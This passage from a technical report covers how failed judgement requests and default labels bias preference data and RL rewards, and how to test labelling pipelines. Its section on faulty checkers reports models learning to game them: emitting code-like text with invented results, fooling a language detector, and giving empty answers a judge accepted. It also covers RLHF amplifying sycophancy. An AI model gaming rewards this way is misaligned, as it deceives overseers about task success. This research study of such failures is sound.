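Randomising the order also does not protect the data if failures depend on the order. Suppose requests fail only when the long response comes second, perhaps because a length limit cuts off the end of the prompt. A default of "first wins" then always credits the short response, and the share is again 55.2 per cent. When failures depend on the preference, as in the case with 720 missing long wins, choosing the default winner by coin toss still gives 56.8 per cent instead of 60.

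The program should draw the order at random for each pair instead of alternating it, because a fixed pattern can line up with another pattern in the file. While rebuilding JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues assigned instruction wordings to items in a fixed rotation. Another part of the program alternated correct and incorrect answers, and the two patterns matched, so the wording revealed the right answer.

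Another safeguard, which doubles the number of judgments, is to judge every pair in both orders. A positional default then produces a reversal, since it picks one response in the first order and the other after the swap. But Zarei and colleagues found that working judges often reverse their verdicts too, so a few per cent of reversals from failed requests would not stand out. If the software instead stores failures as "Equal", pairs that fail in both orders would make the judge look more reliable, because the measure of order consistency that Zarei and colleagues use counts "Equal" in both orders as agreement.

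### Reweighting the answers that arrived

A developer can sometimes correct for missing judgements by giving more weight to answered pairs of the kinds that fail most often. Each answered pair gets a weight of one divided by the estimated chance that a pair of its kind gets an answer.

Suppose the 10,000 pairs consist of 5,000 coding prompts, where annotators prefer the long response 80 per cent of the time, and 5,000 chat prompts, where they prefer it 40 per cent of the time. The overall share is 60 per cent, as before. Requests fail for 15 per cent of coding pairs and 1 per cent of chat pairs, which again makes 800 failures. Within each group, failures are independent of which response the annotator prefers.

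| | Answered pairs | Long wins | Weight per pair | Weighted long wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4,250 | 3,400 | 1/0.85 | 4,000 |
| Chat | 4,950 | 1,980 | 1/0.99 | 2,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 5,380 | | 6,000 |

Dropping the failures leaves too few coding pairs, so the share comes out at 58.5 per cent unless the remaining pairs are weighted, which brings it to exactly 60. The developer needs to know only which requests failed and which prompts were about coding. If defaults have already overwritten the failures and the dataset has no status field, the developer cannot calculate the chance of an answer.

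Reweighting cannot repair the case with 720 missing long wins if the recorded data do not explain why long wins go missing more often. Every pair then has the same estimated chance of an answer, 92 per cent, so every pair gets the same weight and the share of long wins stays at 57.4 per cent. The correct weights would use an 88 per cent chance for pairs that the long response wins and 98 per cent for the others, but nobody can calculate those figures from the answered pairs alone.

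The method also needs some answers from every group. If a judge refuses every question about a certain drug, there are no answers to give more weight to. If it answers 2 per cent of them, each answer stands in for 50 pairs, and a few unusual judgements can change the result substantially.

To correct bias that reweighting cannot remove, the developer has to obtain some of the missing judgements. Suppose a person judges a random sample of 200 of the 800 failed pairs and prefers the long response in 180, or 90 per cent. The failed pairs make up 8 per cent of the dataset, so they add an estimated 7.2 percentage points to the 52.8 per cent already recorded as long wins, for a total of 60 per cent. Because the failed pairs are such a small share of the data, sampling error in the 200 judgements shifts this total by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The estimate assumes that the person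 applies the same standard as the original judge, which the developer can check on pairs that both have judged.

Responses that a product's users leave unrated are harder to correct for. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) attempts this with a statistical model of how the feedback arises, which divides the samples into hidden groups. The resulting training objective is unbiased in theory, but it assumes, among other things, that an action such as copying a response shows approval. A misclick would violate that assumption.

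### One timeout in a group of eight

In group-relative reinforcement learning, a default reward affects every response in the group, because each response's advantage depends on the others' rewards. Suppose a model writes eight solutions and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so correct solutions get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones get −1. Now suppose the checker times out on one of the correct solutions.

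| Treatment of the timeout | Other three correct solutions | Timed-out correct solution | Four wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timeout | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Reward of 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Reward of 0.5 | +1.21 | +0.13 | −0.94 |
| Excluded from the group | +1.15 | None | −0.87 |

A reward of 0 makes training push the model away from the timed-out solution exactly as hard as from the wrong ones. It also weakens the push away from the wrong solutions and strengthens the push towards the remaining correct ones. These figures use the population standard deviation. Code that uses the sample standard deviation gives that solution +0.94 without the timeout and −0.72 with it.

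Excluding the timed-out solution avoids the false penalty, but the other solutions' advantages still differ from what they would have been, because the group now appears to have three correct solutions out of seven. If correct solutions time out more often than wrong ones, exclusion makes prompts look harder than they are. Dropping failed comparisons that one kind of response would usually have won introduces the same bias.

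Over many groups, random timeouts weaken the training signal without reversing it. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, model a checker that wrongly passes a share $\rho^+$ of incorrect answers and wrongly fails a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones. For a response whose true reward is $r^*$, the average recorded reward is

$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $\rho^+$, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of checker errors. This leaves the true signal multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. If 8 per cent of checks time out and score 0, $\rho^+$ is zero, $\rho^-$ is 0.08 and the factor is 0.92.

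Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor, which depends on how hard the prompt is. By El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, the signal keeps 92 per cent of its strength on a prompt the model solves half the time, but only 73 per cent on one it solves nine times out of ten. On an easy prompt, a few false zeros account for much of the variation in rewards.

El Mansouri and colleagues show that correcting the rewards by rescaling them before computing the advantages has no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the rescaling. Raising each pass from 1 to 1/0.92, for example, would leave the advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues' method also changes the divisor, and it estimates the error rates from examples with known answers. For a timeout, a developer can avoid this estimation by storing the failure in a status field and excluding the response.

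The effect also depends on whether failures cluster. If each check independently has an 8 per cent chance of timing out, 49 per cent of groups of eight contain at least one timeout. If an outage always hits whole groups, only 8 per cent of groups are affected, but if timeouts are scored 0, those groups provide no training signal. Checker errors seem to cluster. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, across 24,998 groups of eight solutions to mathematics problems. At that correlation, eight solutions provide about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. The study covers wrong verdicts rather than timeouts, and part of the correlation may arise because some prompts are harder than others.

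Exclusion does not help when one check decides the reward for a whole group of answers. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the software tries to prove only the group's most common answer. A failed proof can mean that the answer is wrong or that the software could not translate or prove it. Giving every answer a reward of 0 would stop learning on that prompt, so the method slightly penalises the most common answer and rewards some of the others.

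That fallback also introduces a bias. Suppose five of the eight solutions give one answer and three give another. Under the paper's formulas, the two groups' rewards differ by only 0.006, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this to advantages of −0.77 for the five and +1.29 for the three. If the five are right and the proof search ran out of time, they get the same penalty as the timed-out solution in the table.

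All these averages assume that every correct solution is equally likely to time out, whatever its other features. Suppose instead that long correct solutions time out 16 per cent of the time and short ones never do. Long correct solutions then receive an average reward of 0.84 and short ones receive 1, so training favours short solutions even though both are correct.

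## What corrupted labels do to the trained model

If long correct solutions time out and score 0, training should in theory favour short ones. How strongly a real model learns this preference depends on how many labels are false and whether the false ones have something in common. Researchers have studied both factors by deliberately reversing labels, adding biased pairs or making a checker err, then comparing the result with a clean run. None of the experiments below used defaults left by failed requests, so each applies only to defaults that cause a similar pattern of errors.

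### Labels reversed at random

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) made an early measurement of how wrong labels affect the trained model in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used DPO to train T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts and reply in dialogues. They treated a larger model's scores as the truth, so they knew the correct label for every pair. They then made 5 to 50 per cent of the labels wrong in three ways: flipping labels at random, making errors more likely on close pairs, and adding random noise to the scores.

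The win rate is how often the larger model preferred the trained model's output to the output from before training. Below 30 per cent noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45 per cent noise but made it worse at 50 per cent. The three kinds of noise were about equally damaging, but none of them favoured a feature such as length. The result therefore applies to error handling that picks a random winner by default, but not to error handling that always picks the short response.

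Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment on reward models. Wu randomly swapped 10 to 50 per cent of the labels in the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preferences, then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) on them and tested both models on clean pairs. DeBERTa's average score gap between the better and the worse response halved with 16 per cent of the labels swapped, and Gemma-2's halved with 33 per cent swapped.

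Swapping 10 per cent of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy, the figure developers usually watch, by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet the resulting model ranked 11 per cent of the test pairs differently from one trained on clean labels, although two models trained on clean labels would probably disagree on some pairs too. The swaps also made scores depend more on response length. The correlation between the two rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent swapped, so label errors that don't favour any kind of response can still make a model rely on a surface feature.

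Wu then used the DeBERTa and Gemma experiments to test which wrong labels do the most damage. Reversing the clearest 30 per cent of pairs left the signal largely intact, while reversing the closest 30 per cent nearly destroyed it. With the closest pairs reversed, DeBERTa disagreed with the clean model on 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with 20 per cent for random swaps at the same rate. This is surprising, because a false label on a clear-cut pair has the steeper loss. Wu attributes the result to close pairs supplying a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns.

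Annotators and judges probably abstain most often on close pairs, so this result is relevant to default labels. But Wu reversed every close pair, whereas a default unrelated to quality would label about half of them correctly, so it should do less harm than the experiment suggests.

### A few hundred pairs that all agree

Far fewer labels are enough when they all favour the same feature. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B reward models on UltraFeedback pairs. They first deleted every pair that contained a list or bold text, then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses differed only in that formatting and the formatted one always won. They tested the models on 200 pairs that also differed only in format.

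| Biased pairs added | Reward model prefers the list | Reward model prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | Not reported |

Random flips at a rate of 0.7 per cent would have barely any visible effect in any of the experiments above. But the design made the pattern unusually easy to learn, because no genuine label contradicted the added ones and the responses in each added pair differed in only one respect. In an ordinary dataset, a default that favours short responses competes with thousands of genuine judgements about length. The experiment is closer to cases where a failure replaces every genuine label in a category. If a judge refuses every question about a certain drug, all the labels on that drug are defaults, and nothing in the data corrects them.

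Reward models can also exaggerate a slight bias in ordinary labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which was used to train several well-known reward models. When only one of two responses used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, and the figure for lists was 65.5 per cent.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested four reward models trained on this collection, using pairs in which one response had been rewritten to exaggerate a single feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. People judged 100 pairs for each feature. On average, the presence of the feature had a correlation of −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with the models' choices, which means people were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated responses and the models were clearly more likely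 to choose them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured amplification between the labels and the reward model, but they did not train a language model against the reward model's scores. They also did not train reward models from scratch on data without the tilt, so the labels are a likely but unproven cause of the models' preferences. Fine-tuning on counterexamples roughly halved the average gap between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated responses, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

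### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

Training a language model against the reward model can then enlarge the preference again. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of annotators whose judgement shifts under prolonged stress. In the example, 20 per cent of labels come from annotators in that state, and the stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to favour a certain kind of response. Where preferences would otherwise split evenly, the share of labels favouring that kind of response rises from 0.50 to 0.53. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the shift.

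These values are illustrative, and the paper presents no evidence that any real dataset contains this bias. A default label could produce the same shift more simply. If requests fail for 6 per cent of evenly matched pairs and the software then always records the same kind of response as preferred, the recorded share is also 0.53.

A reward model that fits this share exactly gives the favoured response an extra 0.12 points. If a language model then trains against these scores with the usual KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, the theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of the favoured response over the other by

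$$e^{0.12/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the factor is 1.13 and the split stays at 53 to 47. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Zhang and colleagues used for DPO, the factor is 3.3 and an even choice becomes 77 to 23. With $\beta = 0.01$, their starting value for PPO (a reinforcement learning method that trains against a reward model), the factor is about 165,000. No real training run gets that far, so the formula shows the direction of the change and what makes it larger, but it doesn't predict the size.

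Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that weak optimisation makes a behaviour more common if the responses that show it have a higher average reward than the starting model's other responses to the same prompt. The size of the change scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the starting model already behaves that way, so the change is small if the model almost never does. Under strong optimisation, average rewards are not enough to predict the direction of the change, because a few responses with extremely high rewards can reverse it.

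To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses led to more agreement with the user on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and to less on the others. The results support the predicted direction, but the test started from existing reward models, so it does not trace the effect to particular labels.

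Zhang and colleagues traced the effect of added preference pairs through to a trained language model. Offline DPO, which uses a fixed set of pairs, made Llama-3-8B write more lists and bold text. Iterative DPO and PPO, which keep scoring the model's new responses during training, increased the formatting further. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did on 60,000. But formatting also increased when the reward model was trained without the added pairs, so the pairs account for only part of the rise.

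### Checkers that err at random or by rule

In reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, it matters whether the error is a false rejection or a false pass. A timeout scored 0 rejects a correct answer, while a timeout scored as a pass accepts a wrong one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added both kinds to a checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained two models for 500 steps and then tested them on 500 new questions with a correct checker:

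| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B, correct | OLMo3-7B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
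| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

False rejections mostly slowed learning, even when they followed a rule, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model whose long answers time out could similarly learn to write shorter ones, and a test of short problems would not reveal the change.

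False passes that followed a rule did much more damage. When any response containing "python" passed, the models learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result. Such responses were common enough at the start to be rewarded often, and they were less accurate than average. Passing responses for the word "Certainly" did less damage because a model can begin with that word and still do the sum correctly. False passes for responses of a certain length usually only delayed learning, but the effect was larger when that length was close to the models' usual 300 tokens.

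The initial error rate predicted the harm poorly. Accepting near misses only above the true value, or only below it, let through fewer wrong answers than accepting both, but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. When the "python" rule worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it. An occasional false pass during an outage is therefore less dangerous than a default that a model can reliably trigger.

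Egashira and colleagues found the same patterns across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but only on arithmetic and with rules they had written themselves. Gupta and Joshi describe faults that arose naturally in an experiment with an AI judge, where five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed. Within about 170 steps, most of the collapsed models had settled into giving empty answers, which the judge accepted.

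### The case for tolerating some errors

A few wrong labels may not matter. Annotators already disagree on more than a quarter of pairs. In the T5 experiments, each additional percentage point of random noise lowered the win rate by less than a point as long as the total stayed below 30 per cent. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model with half its training labels replaced at random still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 0.843 for one trained on clean labels. Many of the replacements would have been right by chance, so the share of wrong labels was probably closer to a quarter.

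Reinforcement learning can be just as robust. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the rewards were reversed for 40 per cent of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9 per cent.

Tolerance for corrupted labels varies between models and set-ups. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of questions had reversed rewards. In another study, reversing the rewards of up to 15 per cent of whole groups lowered scores by at most two points, while reversing 10 per cent of individual responses lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. The result for individual responses is more relevant here because a stray timeout affects one response in a group. The random errors that El Mansouri and colleagues added lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the amount of error, though part of that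 loss may come from a training setting they left out.

The most striking evidence that models can tolerate corrupted labels is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. One possible reason is that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen reproduced the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gain to a detail of the training algorithm or to the model's existing ability, and the question is still open. The answer matters for much of this literature because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model.

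At a failure rate of 1 or 2 per cent, a default that picks each response equally often and affects all kinds of prompts alike is unlikely to change a model noticeably. The experiments with random errors don't show whether this also holds for a default that favours short answers or one language. A developer has to check the logs to know which kind of default the pipeline has.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

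Several variants of DPO try to make training less sensitive to false labels. The simplest, conservative DPO, was proposed by Eric Mitchell in 2023. It assumes that any label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and mixes the ordinary loss with the loss for the reversed pair:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2, and widening the gap further raises the loss. This limits how far one false label can shift the model, but it also moves every preference towards an even split.

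Robust DPO, the correction for random flips mentioned earlier, subtracts the reversed loss instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Its assumption of random flips fails for a default that always points one way. In the earlier example, with a true share of 60 per cent for long responses and 8 per cent of requests failing at random, each loss would lead a model to learn the following share:

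| Training method | Default picks a random winner | Default picks the short response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 59.2% | 55.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| Robust DPO | 60.0% | 55.8% |
| Ordinary DPO without the failed pairs | 60.0% | 60.0% |

In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the true share of wrong labels, which is 4 per cent in the first column and 4.8 per cent in the second. Robust DPO increases the error if the default is frequent enough to reverse the majority. With 20 per cent failures, for example, the recorded share is 48 per cent and the correction lowers it to 47.4 per cent. Dropping the failed pairs works in both columns because these failures are random.

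Newer methods don't assume that every label has the same error rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that noise in preference data typically depends on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate how likely each label is to have flipped, given the content of the pair. Estimates for each label suit defaults better than a single rate does, since requests often fail more for some topics or lengths.

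The labels alone are not enough to identify the cause of a preference. A recorded share of 55.2 per cent for long responses could mean that annotators preferred them 55.2 per cent of the time, or that annotators preferred them 60 per cent of the time and a default replaced some of those labels.

*PLC-DPO* (2026), a more recent method, also estimates a flip probability for each pair. In a test with 20 per cent of labels flipped, the average estimate was 0.47 for the flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. Given one pair of each kind, the method ranked the flipped one as more suspicious 73 per cent of the time, which is useful but far from reliable. Labels from a consistent default would probably be harder to find than these flips, because once a model has learned to favour short responses, the false labels look plausible and the genuine ones look suspicious.

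Outside information helps more. Gupta and Joshi describe a correction for reinforcement learning that sends about 10 per cent of a checker's rejections to a second, small checker to estimate how many are false. This correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the errors depended on the format of the answer. The same type of correction failed when the reference answers were the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates.

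A developer who knows which feature the errors favour can correct for it during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to produce two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the number of list items. The preference for lists fell from 92.5 to 54.0 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on RewardBench. If an error-handling default favoured short responses, the developer could apply the same penalty to length, but this would also remove any real preference that annotators had for shorter answers.

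## Testing the pipeline before and during training

Correcting for false labels during training requires knowing something about which labels are false. Keeping defaults out of the data is easier, and a developer can do most of that work before training starts. The six steps are to store a status with every label, reconcile the counts, cause failures on purpose, insert pairs with known answers, check the sign of the reward, and set alarms that can stop the run.

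Loss and average reward, which developers usually watch, cannot replace these steps. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a measurement as blind to a type of failure if it returns a normal-looking value while the system is failing and no other signal in use reveals the discrepancy. The blindness is incidental if someone could add a measurement that would reveal the failure, and structural if the available signals cannot reveal it. Blindness to a default written after a timeout is incidental while the request log exists, but structural for someone who has only the chosen and rejected texts and cannot have them judged again. The paper has a single independent author, and its estimate that about half of AI incidents are silent rests on only 36 verifiable cases, so the definition is more useful than the estimate.

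*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested monitoring tools on 20 reproduced real-world silent errors in training software. Detectors that watched signals such as loss and accuracy caught two, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck, the tool introduced in the paper, caught 18, each within one training step. It learns rules from correct runs, such as that copies of the same weights on different processors must match, and reports any violation. But labels need separate checks, because TrainCheck monitors the model and the optimiser, and both work correctly when a training pair is in the wrong order.

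### Store a status with every label

The program needs to create a row for each request before it sends the request. The status field starts as "pending" and changes to "judged", "tied", "skipped" or "failed" once the outcome is known. If the program crashes halfway, the row stays "pending" and can't be mistaken for a judgement. The column must never default to "judged", because an error handler that writes a default label and omits the status would then record that label as a judgement.

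The preference goes in a separate column that can be empty. A database constraint can allow a value there only if the status is "judged". If an error handler then tries to save a winner after a timeout, it triggers an error unless it also writes a false status.

The export to training should select only rows marked "judged" or "tied". A rule that only excludes rows marked "failed" may give the same result at first, but it will also let in rows with any status added later, such as "expired". The export should include ties only if the trainer's loss accepts them, and leave them out if the trainer expects a chosen and a rejected text.

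OpenAI returns a similar record when a developer runs a grader, its term for a program or model that scores responses during fine-tuning. The record includes the reward and separate flags for a model grader's unreadable reply, refusal or server error. OpenAI's documentation also lists flags for runtime and server errors in graders written in Python. A status like this has to stay with the label in every later file. It also lets a developer apply a rule like Hy-Memory's and keep platform failures out of the record of a model's behaviour.

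The row should also contain the judge's raw reply, the display order, the number of attempts and the parser version. If a developer finds a bug like the one that parsed "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT", they can parse the saved replies again without paying for new judgements.

### Reconcile the counts

Every finished request has exactly one status, so the totals must add up at each stage. Suppose a project sends 10,000 requests:

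| Outcome | Requests | Preferences expected in the training file |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 9,040 | 9,040 |
| Tie | 410 | 0 |
| Skip | 190 | 0 |
| Error | 360 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,040 |

The training file has 9,400 preferences, 360 more than expected, because the error handler stored each of the 360 errors as a label. A developer can confirm this by looking up the extra rows by request ID. The lookup is needed because 190 skips and 170 ties ending up in the file would produce the same surplus.

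The file can be wrong even when the totals match. If another bug had dropped 360 real preferences, the file would contain exactly 9,040 rows, and 360 of them would still be false. The comparison by ID catches this too. It should count requests rather than attempts, so a retry does not look like a new item. If one request produces several labels, the expected number changes. For example, a ranking of nine responses should add either 36 pairs or none.

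Comparing a step's input with its output also works elsewhere in training software. Jiang and colleagues describe an input processor for the Pixtral model that returned only the first item of each batch, so training silently ignored the rest. TrainCheck found the fault because the batch size changed during the step.

### Cause failures on purpose

Error handlers run rarely, and ordinary tests often miss them. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined code that AI coding agents had added to software projects and found that tests missed 81.0 per cent of the new Python lines inside blocks that catch exceptions. For Java it was 86.0 per cent, though from only 43 lines.

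Faulty error handling is a major cause of severe outages in other software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five large-scale data systems, including Cassandra and Redis. Of the 48 failures that affected all or most users, 92 per cent resulted from incorrect handling of non-fatal errors that the software had explicitly signalled. Some handlers were empty or only wrote a line to a log. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the fault in 58 per cent of these 48 failures.

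These figures do not show how often pipelines store false labels, because Yuan and colleagues started from failures that users had noticed. A false label causes no outage, and nobody reports it. But the results are a strong reason to test the error handlers directly.

AI-written code may need such tests even more. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, used a rule-based scanner to look for code that hides failures, such as a function that reports success after a failed save, in 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each, about 1.8 times the 0.242 in the human files. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study's only author also designed the scanner and some of the patterns it flags are harmless in context.

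To test a labelling pipeline, the developer replaces the judge, the annotator's screen or the checker with a stand-in that fails on command. The tests should cover each type of failure at each stage:

| Stage | Failure to cause | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Timeout, dropped connection, "too many requests" error | Failed, no label |
| Annotator's screen | Skip, expired time limit, untouched slider | No label |
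| AI judge | Refusal, empty reply, valid JSON with blank fields | Failed, no label |
| Parser | Cut-off reply, "7–8", a score of 11 | Failed, no label, raw reply kept |
| Batch | One reply missing from the middle | Batch rejected, no label moved to another item |
| Aggregation | One of three votes missing, then all three | A result based on two votes, then no label |
| Automatic checker | Crash, or a timeout on a solution known to work | No reward, neither 0 nor 1 |
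| Export | One row of every status | Only "judged" and "tied" rows in the file |

Most tests of error handling can be unit tests, which run one small piece of code in isolation. Yuan and colleagues found that a unit test could reproduce 77 per cent of the failures they studied. But at least one test should run through the whole pipeline, because even when a function handles errors correctly, the code that calls it can insert a default label. If 100 of 2,000 test requests fail in known places, exactly those 100 rows should have no label at the end.

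The developer should also check that the tests can fail. Putting a line such as `return 1` back into the error handler should make them fail. This method is called mutation analysis. *torchtest2* (2026), a paper on checks for PyTorch models, uses it to compare testing tools by adding silent bugs to healthy models and recording which tools detect them.

### How faults escape the learning curve

In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Gou and Lu tested several ways of noticing silent faults in reinforcement learning runs on simulated control tasks. In these tasks, one program (the environment) runs the simulated world and another (the trainer) trains the model that acts in it. The trainer sends actions to the environment, which sends back observations, rewards and signals that an episode has ended. A value can change on the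 way without raising an error, much as a failed judgement can become a label.

The four tasks were balancing a pendulum, making one simulated robot run and another hop, and pushing an object with a seven-joint arm. Gou and Lu injected 21 kinds of fault into the exchange on three of the tasks and 23 on the hopping task. They replaced observations, actions or rewards with zeros, with the previous step's values or with values from another copy of the environment. They also rounded numbers, invented or removed episode endings, and skipped steps while filling in the missing reply. They applied each fault to one value, 1 per cent of values or every value, and tested two more levels on the pendulum. Three random seeds for each combination gave 900 faulty runs. Two further faults changed only the trainer's log.

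| Check | What it compares | Faulty runs it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-curve threshold | The rise in reward with a fixed minimum | At most 10%, or 33–48% when every value was wrong |
| Spread of seeds | The final reward with ten fault-free runs | At most 21%, unless every value was wrong |
| Final weights | The trained model with a fault-free run from the same seed | 888 of 900 |
| Step ledger | Both programs' records of every step | All 585 on which Gou and Lu used it |

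Many of the faults did not show in the curves because ordinary variation between runs hid them. On the pendulum, changing one value moved the final reward by a median of 15 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 11. On the hopping task, the median change was 197 points and the standard deviation was 259.

Replacing every reward with 0 was particularly misleading on the pendulum and the arm. The best possible score on both is 0, so the log showed perfect performance, but the trained pendulum models actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. The threshold still caught this fault on the pendulum because the logged reward never rose, but someone who checked only the final logged reward would have thought training had succeeded.

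Gou and Lu built the step ledger by putting one recorder around the environment and another on the trainer's side, then comparing the two records step by step. The ledger caught every fault and located each one at the first wrong value. It raised no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault. On the pendulum, it added a median of 3 per cent to training time. It also worked when the two programs ran on different machines, where comparing final weights is useless because tiny numerical differences change the weights even without a fault.

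The detection rate is perfect partly by definition, since Gou and Lu define a fault at this boundary as a difference between the two records. The experiment does show that comparing the records is practical, adds little overhead and produces no false alarms. A log of rewards kept only on the trainer's side caught none of the faults in the exchange, because it contained the values after they had changed. In a labelling pipeline, the equivalent would be to record the judge's reply before any error handler runs, record the label again where the trainer reads it, and match the two by request ID.

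Nobody has shown that the 3 per cent overhead or the detection rate carries over to language models. The experiments used one training algorithm on simulated tasks with frequent rewards. A parser converts the judge's reply into a preference label, so a ledger for labels would have to parse the stored reply again with separately written code. The method cannot detect errors inside the environment, just as a labelling ledger would accept a judge's bad verdict. Gou and Lu compared the records only after each run, so their ledger could not have stopped a run early.

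Most of the faults that passed both curve checks did little measurable harm. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed, 723 produced models that scored no more than three standard deviations below fault-free ones. This agrees with the evidence that training can tolerate a few random errors, though Gou and Lu warn that it may not hold where rewards are rare or episodes long. They also list faults from public software, including one in the RLlib library that, under certain conditions, gave an agent a default reward of 0 instead of the environment's actual reward.

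Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) report better results for training curves in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*. They injected 16 types of fault into language-model training on an arithmetic-style task, in 768 runs. Their detector, which used signals such as reward and response length, achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms) of 88 per cent on obvious faults and 74 per cent on subtle ones. But they kept only the runs in which the fault left its expected trace in those signals. Curves are therefore worth watching for faults that disrupt training, but normal-looking curves are only weak evidence that the labels are correct.

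### Insert pairs with known answers

Before collecting real labels, the developer can disconnect the judge and send a hundred pairs through the pipeline, each in both orders. Every request fails, so no labels should come out. If some do, their pattern identifies the default:

| Labels with the judge disconnected | Default |
|---|---|
| The same display position wins in both orders | A fixed position |
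| Response A wins in both orders | A fixed response |
| Winners vary at random | A random choice |
| Every pair is a tie | A tie |

Exposing a default that always favours response A requires pairs in which response B is clearly better, such as one where B answers a simple question correctly and A is about a different subject. Swapping the order alone would not expose it, because the verdicts agree and look reliable.

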